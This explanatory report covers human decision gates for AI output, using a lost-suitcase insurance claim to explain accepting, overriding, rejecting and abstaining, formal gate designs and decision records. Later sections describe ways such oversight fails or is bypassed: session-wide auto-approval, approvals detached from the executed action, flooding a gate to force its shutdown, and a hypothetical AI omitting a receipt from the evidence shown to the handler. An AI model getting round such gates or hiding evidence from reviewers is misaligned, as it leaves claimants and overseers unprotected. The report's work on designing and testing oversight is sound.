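# Human decision gates for AI output: accepting, overriding, rejecting and abstaining, and the records each requires

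## What a human decision gate is and what its four outcomes mean

A human decision gate is a step in a process where an AI system's output remains a proposal until a named person decides what happens to it. Insurers, hospitals, engineering firms and software teams use these gates where a wrong output could cost money or do harm.

In a hypothetical case, a traveller claims 600 pounds on a travel insurance policy for a lost suitcase and its contents. The insurer's AI system deducts 100 pounds for the excess (the part of any loss that the policyholder bears) and 80 pounds for wear, and proposes a payment of 420 pounds. A claims handler then has four options. If the handler accepts the proposal, the insurer pays 420 pounds. If the handler notices a receipt showing that the suitcase was a week old, they can override the proposal by removing the deduction for wear and paying 500 pounds. If the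 handler rejects the proposal, the insurer makes no payment and the claim goes back for a new assessment. The handler can also abstain, for example because the claimant is a neighbour, in which case the 420 pounds remains a proposal and the file passes to a colleague.

Until someone decides, the 420 pounds are a *candidate output*, meaning an output that an AI system proposes. An output becomes *final* when it takes effect in the world or in a system of record, such as when a bank transfer goes through or a report is issued. A *decision gate* is a step that a candidate output cannot pass until an authorised person, the *reviewer*, makes an explicit decision. A *decision record* is the stored account of one decision. It contains the candidate output, the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer's identity, the outcome, the reason (or *rationale*) and the time.

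Whether an output is a candidate or final does not depend on how good the AI system is. Tan (2026) argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that producing an output never by itself makes it acceptable, however capable the generator is. Acceptance needs things that generation does not supply: a requirement, a way of checking the output against it, a rule for admission, and a plan for when the evidence falls short. A better claims system would make fewer bad proposals, but its outputs would still be proposals.

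### In the loop and on the loop

The usual phrase for this is "human in the loop", which has meant several things. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace three lineages of the phrase. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's interactions help train the model. The phrase can therefore describe both someone who labels training images and someone who releases payments.

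Baum and Laux (2026) replace the loop metaphor with a causal test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot effectively produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux call the first role a gate and the second a switch.

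An older scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, places approval and veto at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On this scale, the difference is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a change in kind. The insurance case supports their view. One insurer pays the 420 pounds once the handler approves, and another pays at five o'clock unless the handler objects. If the handler is ill that day, the first insurer pays no claims, while the second pays all of them.

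If an output needs a sign-off to take effect, Baum and Laux write, "the endorsement is a gate, however routine", so a sign-off counts even if it takes little effort. A delayed sign-off also counts. For example, an insurer that holds the day's proposals until a handler releases them in one batch has a gate, provided that no proposal goes out without that release.

Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on which output one has in mind. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroutes around traffic by itself, so the same driver is in the loop for lanes and on the loop for routes. An insurer might likewise put a human decision gate on payments but let the AI system write to claimants for missing receipts unsupervised. An outsider therefore learns little from the statement "We keep a human in the loop" unless the output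 is named.

Product terms can blur the distinction further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a design guide, describes a "soft gate", where the AI agent proceeds while the user receives a notice and can undo the action, and a "hard gate", where the agent must wait for explicit approval. The soft gate fails the causal test, so it is not a gate. The hard gate may not be one either, because the guide also allows the agent to proceed with a "safe default" if the user does not respond in time. It is still a gate if the default is to hold the money, but if the default is to pay the 420 pounds, the insurer has built a veto window, even though it includes an approval button.

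A person can be causally necessary to a decision without being useful. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judging anything is in the loop, but Baum and Laux deny that this person oversees the system. They reserve "human oversight" for someone on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene, though they allow that one person may hold both roles, with some conflict between them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk, such as by correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or escalating a decision. A reviewer at a gate can do all of these. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A process can qualify as a gate without satisfying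 a legal duty of oversight.

### Accept, override and reject

Accepting a candidate makes it final without changes. Tan writes that recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness", so an accept is not evidence that the candidate was right. The handler's click authorises the insurer's payment of 420 pounds, but it doesn't make the deduction for wear correct.

Clicking a button marked "accept" may not make a decision final. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended treatment and tests to primary care physicians whose patients had chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Clicking "accept" put the recommended orders into a shopping cart, where the physician could sign them, leave them pending or cancel them. Physicians placed the recommended blood test in the cart after 28.2 percent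 of alerts but signed only 32.5 percent of those orders. The decision gate in that system was the signature, and counting accepts would have overstated the number of blood tests physicians approved roughly threefold.

The reviewer turns down the candidate in both an override and a reject, but only an override makes another result final at the same gate. That replacement can be the reviewer's amended version of the candidate or a different result altogether. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) has a field for what the human decided instead, which would be empty after a reject.

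A decision to pay nothing can be hard to classify. If the handler concludes that the policy does not cover suitcases and sends the claimant a letter of refusal, that is an override, because a payment of zero is now final and the claimant can dispute it. A handler who instead sends the proposal back for reassessment has rejected it, and the claimant is still waiting for a decision. Nothing has been paid in either case, and software with a single "decline" button would store both as the same event.

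Rejecting a candidate does not necessarily mean that it was wrong. In Tan's worked example, a structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar, the computed stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they had stopped depending on the fineness of the computational mesh. The stress criteria therefore did not pass and went to engineering judgement. Tan's general rule is that insufficient evidence should lead to rejection, a fallback fixed in advance or a decision by an authorised person, never to acceptance by default.

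In medicine, however, "override" often means closing an alert without taking its recommendation. Samal and colleagues studied a hard-stop alert, which physicians had to accept, defer or override with a reason. It fired 1,243 times, and physicians overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those cases, the reason they picked was repeating the blood pressure measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient, all of which postpone the decision. They picked "will order different dose", the only listed reason that replaces the candidate with another result, only 11 times. A few physicians typed comments such as "already discussed" or "done", which the researchers classed as agreement.

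*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of nursing and hospital data systems, also cautions against reading overrides as fatigue, inattention or unsafe care, since an override may reflect a duplicate message or a justified clinical decision. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* reports that a nurse who uses the override function on a hospital drug cabinet bypasses the pharmacist's verification, so in that setting "override" means bypassing a human check. An *override rate*, meaning the share of reviewed candidates that reviewers override or reject, is therefore hard to compare across fields without knowing what each field counted.

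### Abstaining, and what resembles it

A reviewer abstains by explicitly declining to decide. The candidate stays pending and someone else takes it up. An absent reviewer or a timed-out session can look the same from the outside, but neither is an abstention because nobody chose not to decide.

Some institutions deliberately treat silence as consent. Under the "silence procedure" used by NATO and other international bodies, a proposed text passes unless a member objects before a deadline. That can work among diplomats who know the rule and track the deadline. Applied to the insurance claim, it would count a handler's absence as approval. To guard against this, the draft protocol in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) requires that a principled "I should not decide this" remain distinguishable from silence, timeout and failure.

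A wrongly recorded recusal is harder to notice. If the handler who knows the claimant can choose only "approve" or "decline", the quickest way to move the file to a colleague may be to click "approve" and add a note. The log then contains an approval by the one person who had said they should not decide. Something similar happened with the kidney disease alert. The override comments that Samal and colleagues collected included "Not PCP" (not the primary care physician) and "managed by specialists". These physicians were declining to decide because the decision belonged to someone else, but the software recorded their responses as overrides.

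The same alert had a "defer" option, labelled "remind me next visit", which physicians chose 182 times. Deferring postponed the alert until the patient's next visit instead of passing it to another doctor, so it was not quite abstention either. It was also the only way to dismiss the alert without giving a justification, and the researchers thought some physicians may have used it as a workaround.

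AI systems can also abstain, which can be confused with a human reviewer abstaining. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a model that answers YES, NO or TBD, where TBD means there is too little certainty to act or to block. In the more familiar design, a classifier learns only yes and no, and a separate rule withholds the answer when confidence falls below a threshold. Machine learning researchers call this a reject option, so in their usage a model "rejects" when it declines to predict. Chandrasekaran's model learns TBD from labelled examples, and an operator can still add thresholds. It was right on 82.6 percent of 44,597 test examples. TBD was its weakest class, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.80, against 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO.

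The system outputs a TBD before any human decision. A TBD may send the case to a person, but Chandrasekaran also allows it to send the case to a policy engine or trigger a search for more evidence. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for AI agents, has a comparable outcome named DEFER, which suspends an action until a person approves or rejects it, a timeout expires or new information arrives, so a deferral can end without anyone having looked at it.

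Sometimes "don't know" is the right answer. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, distinguishes abstention within a task, such as a correct verdict of "indeterminate" on a clinical case, from escalation, the decision to send a finished result to human review. A reviewer can accept an "indeterminate" like any other candidate. If the AI returned "TBD" on the insurance claim, the handler would receive the file without a figure and could work out a payment or also abstain. The record should show whether the AI, the handler or both abstained.

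### Automation bias

The main doubt about gates is whether reviewers pay enough attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it. Aviation researchers described it first, according to the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion*, and others later documented it in medical decision support. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that people with this bias overlook problems a system fails to flag and act on advice that is wrong. A biased handler might miss a forged receipt because the AI system raised no warning, or accept the deduction for wear despite having the week-old receipt in view. Proposed explanations include a belief that the machine judges better and a preference for mental shortcuts. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, people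 were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues list two related problems. Anchoring occurs when a figure that people see before forming their own view influences that view. Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. All three problems make people more likely to accept, which is usually the outcome that takes the least work. An acceptance caused by any of them can leave the same record as one that followed a careful reading.

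### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal models of gates can prove that, under their assumptions, no candidate becomes final without a decision. An insurer's software has to be tested to see whether it meets those assumptions, and no proof covers the handler's thinking. Published record formats establish what a record could contain, but they cannot make the contents true. Shahid and colleagues, for example, say their protocol cannot defend against a person who approves without reading. Reconstruction tests check whether someone who has only the records can work out how a past decision was made. Their results hold only for the records and readers tested, and a rationale that the reviewer made up afterwards may still pass.

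Controlled experiments are the best way to learn whether AI advice changes what reviewers decide, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can plant errors. However, their conditions are artificial. *Augmentation or erosion* credits one study of 27 radiologists with strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

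Logs of working systems cover real decisions, often in large numbers, but they record clicks, and people can make the same click for different reasons. Logs can also miss some of a system's influence on decisions. In the trial that Samal and colleagues drew on, physicians signed few orders from inside the alert, yet they signed orders in line with its advice for 49.9 percent of patients, compared with 34.6 percent where physicians never saw it. The alert log recorded only what physicians did inside the alert, so it missed much of the effect.

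Laws set out the duties of reviewers and their employers, and decided cases show which gates failed under scrutiny and why. But because cases come from disputes and investigations, they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary gate works.

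## Formal models of the gate: how a candidate is kept from becoming final

Engineers usually describe a gate as a *state machine*, which lists the states something can be in and the events that may move it from one state to another. An event not listed for the current state changes nothing. In the insurance case, the proposal to pay 420 pounds changes state, and the main question is which events can make it final.

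The table below is a minimal version for the insurer. It includes an "authorised" state between the reviewer's decision and the payment, because several kinds of failure happen between the two.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Who or what may trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A candidate arrives with its evidence | Pending | The AI system |
| Pending | Accept | Authorised, at the proposed amount | A reviewer with authority for that amount |
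| Pending | Override | Authorised, at the reviewer's amount | A reviewer with authority for the new amount |
| Pending | Reject | Rejected | A reviewer with authority over the claim |
| Pending | Abstain | Pending, with another reviewer | The current reviewer |
| Pending | The deadline passes | Pending, with a supervisor | The clock |
| Pending or authorised | The candidate or its evidence changes | Withdrawn; the new version starts as pending | The AI system, the claimant or staff |
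| Authorised | The payment goes through | Final | The payment system, once |

Only the last row ends in "final", and it starts from "authorised", a state that only an accept or an override can produce. An abstention and a missed deadline both leave the candidate pending with someone new, so the log has to record which one happened.

Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, describes waiting in the notation of DEVS, a formalism for simulating systems that respond to events. Each state *s* has a time advance, *t*ₐ(*s*), the length of time the system stays in that state before moving on by itself. Seck gives a suspended case a time advance of infinity, so only an outside event, such as a reviewer's decision, can move it. An insurer, for example, can still set a deadline for reassigning the file, but not one that changes what the claimant receives.

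### The rules, and what fails without them

A candidate must not be able to become final without a decision, because even one exception makes the gate optional. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces this rule to complete mediation, an old principle of computer security under which a system checks every access to every object. The insurer's payment system must therefore refuse any instruction that lacks a decision, whether it comes from the AI system, an overnight batch job or an administrator's script.

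An approval button can easily record assent without controlling the payment. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an effective gate ties the review to an enforcement point, so that a rejection or an amendment changes what the software can do next. The book recommends following a proposed action from approval to lasting change, and testing in a contained environment what happens when part of the gate breaks.

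Settings can also let a candidate become final without a human decision. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that pauses an AI agent when its code calls a sensitive tool. The agent resumes after explicit approval, but if someone has configured automatic approval, it still pauses and then resumes without anyone deciding.

Permission for a whole session has a similar effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 agent products, most of which ask before each command or call. Some also let the user decide once for many actions, as with session-wide permissions in Copilot CLI and the "always allow" option in Claude Code. Only the grant then passes through a gate, not the commands that follow. Baum and Laux call a person's involvement "anticipatory" when the person sets the limits before a system runs, and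 they class it as being on the loop.

A candidate must not take effect without a decision. A *fail-open* gate stops enforcing this rule when a component breaks or a check times out, while a *fail-closed* gate keeps holding the candidate back. *Faramesh* is strictly fail-closed and denies the action if a failure prevents the software from producing a valid decision record. Das (2026), in *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences (DAS Protocols)*, considers an attacker who floods the gate, hoping its operators will switch it off to restore service, and requires the gate to keep refusing even then. Failing closed causes delay, but an insurer can tolerate that because it can make a late payment more easily than recover a wrong one. Where delay is dangerous, as in an emergency shutdown, a gate may be the wrong control.

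Reviewers can take days, so a pending case has to survive a software restart. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a production system that stores pending approvals for this reason. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026), on a toolkit for building agent workflows, explains that without a saved checkpoint, a high-risk case cannot finish after the pause because the software has no record of where it stopped. It also explains that a workflow without the review step can report "completed" although its decision record no longer matches what a reviewer would have approved. The missing checkpoint is the safer fault, since people notice a stuck case sooner than a wrong one that looks finished.

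An approval must apply only to what was on the reviewer's screen. Suppose the handler opens the claim at 10:00 and sees 420 pounds. At 10:02 the AI system reruns the assessment and proposes 460 pounds, and at 10:03 the handler clicks "accept". If the approval refers only to the claim number, the insurer pays 460 pounds, a figure the handler never saw. A *content hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, prevents this because it changes if the file changes. The approval includes the hash of what the handler saw, and the payment system blocks the payment if that hash does not match the current file.

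The hash has to cover the evidence as well as the amount. If it covers only the 420 pounds, it stays the same when the airline writes that it has found the suitcase. If it also covers the letter, the old approval no longer matches and the gate reopens. The hash still only identifies the file and doesn't show what the handler read in it. The software must also act on the hashed file itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a case in which unvalidated command construction weakened the link between the proposal under review and the command that ran.

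The software should check the reviewer's authority at the moment of decision. If it checks only when it assigns the case, a claims handler suspended on Monday can still approve payments on Tuesday from an open session. Abstaining needs an exception, because a reviewer without authority to accept a claim must still be able to pass it on.

A decision that arrives twice must take effect only once. Duplicates occur when people double-click or software resends a message because the reply was lost. If each approval has its own identifier and the payment system records which identifiers it has used, the second copy has no effect.

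Finally, the change of state and its log entry must succeed or fail together. Otherwise, the insurer could authorise a payment it cannot explain, or log a decision that never took effect. A database can save both in one indivisible step, called an *atomic* transaction. But a bank transfer happens outside the insurer's database, so the insurer must confirm the payment separately.

All these rules concern what *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls a mechanical gate, which blocks an action until a condition is met. An attentional gate shows a person evidence and requires them to make a decision. A human decision gate needs both, but state machines describe only the mechanical part.

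### CHAP's acceptance sequence

CHAP, the draft protocol by Shahid and colleagues, is a published example of most of these rules. Every message in a CHAP workspace, the shared space for one team or process, goes to a service called the Coordinator. When the handler sends an approval, the Coordinator works through these steps:

1. Read the message and check that it has the right form.
2. Check that the workspace exists and is active, and that it supports the requested action.
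3. Check that the sender is a known participant and that the recipient is valid.
4. Check that the sender's role and authority cover the action.
5. Check that the message is recent and is not a repeat.
6. If the workspace uses digital signatures, verify the signature and the key behind it.
7. Apply the rules for that kind of action, such as which states it may start from.
8. Apply the workspace's policy and the limits of its operating mode.
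9. Store the new state and add the log entry, atomically.
10. Notify the recipients.

To pass the test for repeats, a message must have an identifier the Coordinator has not seen before, a timestamp no earlier than that of the sender's previous message, and the hash of the latest log entry. The hash requirement stops an attacker from resending an old approval after new entries have been logged. It may also inconvenience honest reviewers. If a colleague's message is logged first, the handler's approval no longer cites the latest entry and must be resent.

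A refused message changes no state and leaves no entry in the evidence log. This keeps the log consistent, but the log would not show repeated attempts to approve payments without authority. Shahid and colleagues suggest keeping the errors from refused messages, where appropriate, to help with debugging. An insurer worried about fraud would want to keep them in any case.

The sequence has no step that compares the approval with the content on the reviewer's screen. In one worked example, a creative agency's client approves a campaign with a signed message containing the hash of the final artwork, so artwork changed later would no longer match the approval. In another, a content moderator's approval identifies the AI's classification only by a reference number. An insurer that adopted CHAP would have to make the hash compulsory itself. It would also have to connect its payment system to the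 Coordinator, because the protocol coordinates and records decisions but does not control every way money can leave.

Shahid and colleagues have built two reference implementations, in TypeScript and Python. Both include all 39 of the protocol's methods and pass the same test suite. The protocol has yet to be evaluated in working organisations. Its acceptance sequence is a recommended example that implementers may vary.

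### Approvals that execute only the act approved

Other designs from 2026 focus on the gap between approving an action and carrying it out. In the simplest, described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves a snapshot of the complete call, including the tool, its parameters and a risk assessment, before it asks for approval. If the approver agrees, the software reloads the snapshot and runs that exact call. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on to the user.

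A snapshot keeps the proposal from changing, but the circumstances around it can still change. If the claimant withdraws the claim while the stored call is awaiting approval, approving the call still pays out 420 pounds. *Faramesh* addresses this by re-evaluating a deferred action under the current policy and state when the approval arrives, so approval cannot by itself release an action that is no longer allowed.

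*Agenra* (2026), a language for defining what AI agents may do, treats each approval as a permit for one exact call. Let Π be the set of permits that reviewers have issued and *U* the set of used ones. A protected call needs a matching permit in Π \ *U*, one that has been issued but not used. The paper proves that each permit allows at most one call, even if the tool fails. The proof goes through the possible steps one by one. Issuing only adds new permits, a permit moves into *U* before the tool runs, and no later step removes it.

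With that order, if the bank's system crashes during the transfer, the permit is gone and the handler must approve the payment again. This prevents an automatic retry from paying the claimant twice. However, the theorem is about calls that leave the local software, and it cannot guarantee what the bank does with a call it receives.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Approved Actions* by also checking the result. Their system, EffectMatch, ties an approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution, then compares the changes that occurred with those on the approved list. In their example, an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid. If the supplier is blocklisted before execution, the approval lapses. If the update also triggers a hidden database rule that creates a notification, the result does not match the approval, and EffectMatch undoes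 both changes before they become permanent.

EffectMatch classifies each result as exact, diverged or indeterminate. A result is indeterminate when the software cannot establish everything that happened, such as when the reply to a payment request is lost. It then stops instead of retrying, because the first request may have worked. The approval can come from a user or an application's own policy, so EffectMatch enforces approvals without ensuring that a person gave them.

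Das's design makes it useless to bypass the gate. The AI's output starts as a "non-effective" act, and a human approval covers that act, its predicted consequence, the approver's role and the policy in force. In the advanced version, the payment system lacks some of the material it needs to complete a transfer, and only a single-use handle released after approval can supply it. An instruction that bypasses the gate lacks the handle, so the payment system cannot carry it out.

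Only some of this has been tested. Zhang and colleagues ran EffectMatch on 206 public business tasks, where it let every clean execution through and stopped every incorrect one they tried. In a stricter test, they fixed the approved results of twelve tasks in advance and planted faults in 39 combinations. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions. When they removed its mechanisms one at a time, the corresponding failures appeared. These tests are good evidence for the software, but they don't show whether a person would have approved the right results.

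*Agenra*'s single-use guarantee is proved for a model, and the automated analysis does not cover approvals that arrive at arbitrary times. Das has published code with 74 tests, but only for the basic version. The advanced version is only described, and Das gives no figures for the delay either version would add. Das's document is an individual draft linked to patent applications, not an internet standard. Tallam argues for the safety properties of the five-plane design but does not formally prove them. The part that makes policy decisions has been built and takes a few microseconds per decision, but nobody has yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark.

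### The insurance claim at the gate

If the handler accepts the pending 420-pound proposal, the software checks that the handler may approve 420 pounds and that the hash matches the current file. It then stores the authorisation with its log entry, and the payment system pays once.

If the handler sees the receipt for the week-old suitcase and overrides the proposal, the approval applies to the new figure of 500 pounds, and the authority check must use that figure too. A handler with a limit of 450 pounds could accept the AI's proposal but could not make this override alone, and software that checked only the original amount would wrongly allow it.

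If the handler rejects the proposal, nothing is payable and the claim returns for assessment. A later proposal is a new candidate that needs its own decision, even if the amount is again 420 pounds.

Now suppose the handler recognises the claimant as a neighbour and abstains at four o'clock on the day the insurer promised an answer. The file passes to a colleague, who has not opened it by the five o'clock deadline. Under the rules in the table, the software moves the file to a supervisor and the 420 pounds stay pending. The log contains an abstention with a reason, followed by a timeout. The insurer can write to the claimant about the delay.

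Paying automatically at five would break the gate because the only person who had looked at the claim had declined to decide it. Refusing automatically would also break the gate. When an agent requests permission to delete a file, denial means that nothing happens, which is why fail-closed designs deny by default. But a letter refusing a claim affects the claimant and starts the time limit for any appeal, so the safe default for this insurer is to keep waiting.

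The state machine provides what computer scientists call *safety*, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, because no money moves without a decision. But it does not provide *liveness*, meaning that something good eventually happens, because abstaining colleagues could pass a file among themselves forever. The insurer therefore needs a final reviewer who must either decide or find someone who can.

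### Shadow, trial and production modes

Organisations often relax a gate as they gain confidence in an AI system. CHAP has three modes for this. In shadow mode, the software records the AI's outputs but delivers none of them, so the insurer can compare them with its handlers' independent decisions. In trial mode, outputs can take effect, but people review every one. In production mode, the insurer's review policy determines which outputs people check.

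Trial mode is a gate only if the review comes before delivery. Shahid and colleagues seem to intend this, since one of their examples contrasts an editor who "gates" during the trial with one who spot-checks in production. Their sample production policy requires full review of high-criticality tasks and of outputs with a confidence score below 0.70. Outputs scoring from 0.70 up to 0.85 get a spot check, and those scoring higher may skip review or go into a sample.

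They suggest that promotion to a freer mode require a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents or policy violations, low rates of override and rejection, and sign-off by a person. A low override rate can mean either that the proposals are good or that reviewers have stopped checking them.

Sampling removes the gate for every case outside the sample. If handlers review one claim in twenty before payment, the other nineteen pass through no gate. If they review it after payment, no gate applies to any of the twenty. Baum and Laux classify periodic review of past decisions as "asynchronous" oversight, which can improve a system's future behaviour but comes too late to change the decision under review.

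A gate can also be removed on a schedule. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue acne prescriptions and loosens oversight in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, then check a weekly sample.

The gate therefore ends with the 100th patient. The 101st receives a prescription that no physician has approved. A physician will review it later and can contact the patient about a mistake, but the prescription will already have taken effect. The clinic could limit the system to a short list of mild treatments for every patient. People would set this limit in advance, so it would restrict what can go wrong without requiring anyone to judge the individual case.

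### Who decides which cases people see

When people review only some cases, the rule that selects those cases determines which ones have a gate. Seck's system, Cognitive Core, assigns each case to one of four tiers. Cases in AUTO and SPOT CHECK run to completion, while those in GATE and HOLD stop for a person. Seck compared the system with two standard agent designs on 11 appeals against refusals to cover medical treatment. Cognitive Core made no "silent errors", meaning wrong determinations that took effect without a signal for human review, while the other two made five and six.

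Those five and six were all the errors that the other designs made, so the comparison is largely between a system with a route to review and two that did not use one. A system can also avoid silent errors by sending every case to a person, so the count is informative only alongside the number of correct cases that reviewers had to see. Eleven appeals are too few to estimate either rate well.

Confidence scores are often used to decide which outputs go to a person, but they can depend heavily on technical choices. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 topics, using eight reasonable configurations. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 percent, but a rule that sent every output scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9 percent of outputs under one configuration and 41.0 percent under another. This was partly because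 the software sometimes took the score from a point in the text before the final answer. Nobody reviewed the flagged outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would handle them.

All eight configurations gave the same label to 191 questions that human coders had labelled differently, so agreement between configurations was not a safe sign that a label was correct. If an insurer sent its handlers only the cases on which the configurations disagreed, the handlers would not see errors like these.

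Another approach is to send people parts of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask which aspects of a decision a human should also judge when an AI system has already scored them all. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking about aspect *j* is β*ⱼ*² × Var(*H*ⱼ⊥). The variance measures how much human judgements of that aspect vary in ways the AI's scores do not explain, and β*ⱼ* measures how strongly this unexplained part predicts the outcome.

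The formula does not favour the aspects on which the AI differs most from human opinion. If the insurer's AI always deducts 20 pounds too much for wear, the insurer can add 20 pounds back without asking anyone. A handler's opinion is worth much more if the AI deducts the same amount for every suitcase regardless of age, because the insurer can't work out the right deduction from the AI's figure.

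Tan and colleagues tested the method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with ten aspects per paper. Human input on three aspects predicted the reviewers' overall scores about as well as input on all ten. However, a language model had extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, and the researchers warn that this probably makes the method look better than it would in use. The researchers also leave the final decision to a person. If an insurer asked its handler only about wear and then paid automatically, there would be no gate on the payment as a whole.

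### What never reaches the gate

A gate applies only to the candidates that reach it. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, examined an AI recruitment tool before a municipality integrated it. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers modelled three ways of fitting it into the existing hiring process, and in all three a person makes the final choice.

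In the lightest version, the tool removes applicants who fail the mandatory requirements, and staff assess everyone else. In the middle version, the AI's ranking replaces the scores that the recruiter and the hiring manager used to give independently. They still meet to choose a shortlist, but they no longer arrive with their own opinions. They can accept the ranking with no effort, but have to read each applicant's detailed scores to depart from it.

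The fullest version has no meeting. Applicants above a threshold go on to tests and interviews with people, and the tool excludes the rest "on AI judgment alone, unseen by any human assessor". The hiring manager has a real choice among those who remain but, however careful, cannot reconsider anyone below the threshold, because the tool has already excluded them. These are models of possible arrangements, not observations of actual hiring.

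The same thing could happen to the insurance claim. If the AI system closes claims that it considers outside the policy and sends handlers only the ones it proposes to pay, no refusal passes through a gate. The traveller with the lost suitcase might then receive nothing without a handler opening the file. The AI could also leave the receipt for the week-old suitcase out of the evidence it shows, and the handler would then decide on 420 pounds without knowing that there was a reason to pay 500. The insurer would have to treat each closure as a candidate output and require a decision on it. It would also have to give handlers the claimant's original documents as well as the AI's selection, so that they could find the missing receipt.

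## Published record formats: what each outcome should record

Suppose the insurer pays the 420 pounds, and a year later the traveller complains that the insurer deducted 80 pounds for wear from a week-old suitcase. By then the handler may have left, and the insurer may have replaced the AI system. The decision record may be the only way to find out whether the handler overlooked the receipt or never had it on screen.

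Several authors published formats for such records in 2026. CHAP covers all four outcomes and much other activity in teams of people and AI agents. Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher, sets out the Decision Event Schema (DES) in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*. DES covers automated decisions in general and has a part for human intervention. Two other formats, one for hospital software and one for AI tools, store only a brief response. Most of these formats have more room for detail when a reviewer changes a candidate than when the reviewer accepts it, but the traveller's complaint is about an acceptance.

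### Fields common to all four outcomes

Whatever the handler decides, a later reader needs to know the outcome, what was on the screen, who made the decision and which rules applied. Software can record everything except the outcome without asking the handler.

| Field | Entry for the insurance claim | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate output | Pay 420 pounds (600 claimed, less 100 for the excess and 80 for wear), with its content hash | Whether the insurer paid what the handler approved |
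| AI system | Claims model 3.2, with a hash of its settings | Whether other claims may contain the same error |
| Evidence shown | Claim form, list of contents, airline's loss report and suitcase receipt, with a hash of each | Whether the receipt was on screen |
| Reviewer and authority | Handler 17, payments up to 1,000 pounds | Whether this person could approve the amount |
| Rules in force | Claims manual, version 8 | Whether the decision followed the rules of that day |
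| Time of display | 9 June, 10:00 | How long the handler had the file open |
| Time of decision | 9 June, 10:03 | Which documents had arrived by then |
| Outcome | Accept, override, reject or abstain | What the payment system should have done next |

Each record must name the version of the AI system that assessed the claim, because the same fault can affect many claims. If the insurer discovers that model 3.2 ignored photographed receipts, it can search for every claim that model 3.2 assessed only if the version was recorded. The record must also state the reviewer's payment limit on the day of the decision, since a staff directory will list only the current limit.

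The evidence shown to the reviewer is the hardest entry to get right. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a forum post on the European Commission's Futurium website, argues that many organisations can show that someone overrode a system but far fewer can show the full context of the decision, though it gives no figures. One reply points out that what a clinician saw exists only at the moment of the decision, so nobody can recover it later unless the software captured it then.

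An insurer that wants to know what the handler saw must store that separately, preferably with a note of which documents the handler opened, although the handler may not have read them all. A list of the documents attached to the claim is not enough, because the receipt may have been behind a tab that the handler never opened. Shahid and colleagues recommend that an AI agent's output cite the records it consulted, with a hash of each, and DES has a similar list of inputs, but both lists describe only what went into the candidate.

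The record needs both the time the output was displayed and the time of the decision, because a single duration can mislead. DES has an optional field for the time between the system's output and the human's action, and *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* suggests that very short times may indicate rubber-stamping. But if the AI system proposed the 420 pounds at seven in the morning and the handler opened the file at ten, the duration would be about three hours, even if the handler clicked "accept" after two seconds. The time between display and decision is more useful.

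### Accept: what the reviewer checked

If an accept record contains only a name, a time and the word "accept", nobody can tell whether the person reviewed the output carefully or approved it by reflex. Shahid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the founder of a small software company approves replies that an AI system drafts to customers. One reply misstates the refund policy, and the customer disputes the charge. The customer's email and the final reply survive, and the draft may remain in the AI provider's logs for thirty days, but the founder never recorded a reason for approving it.
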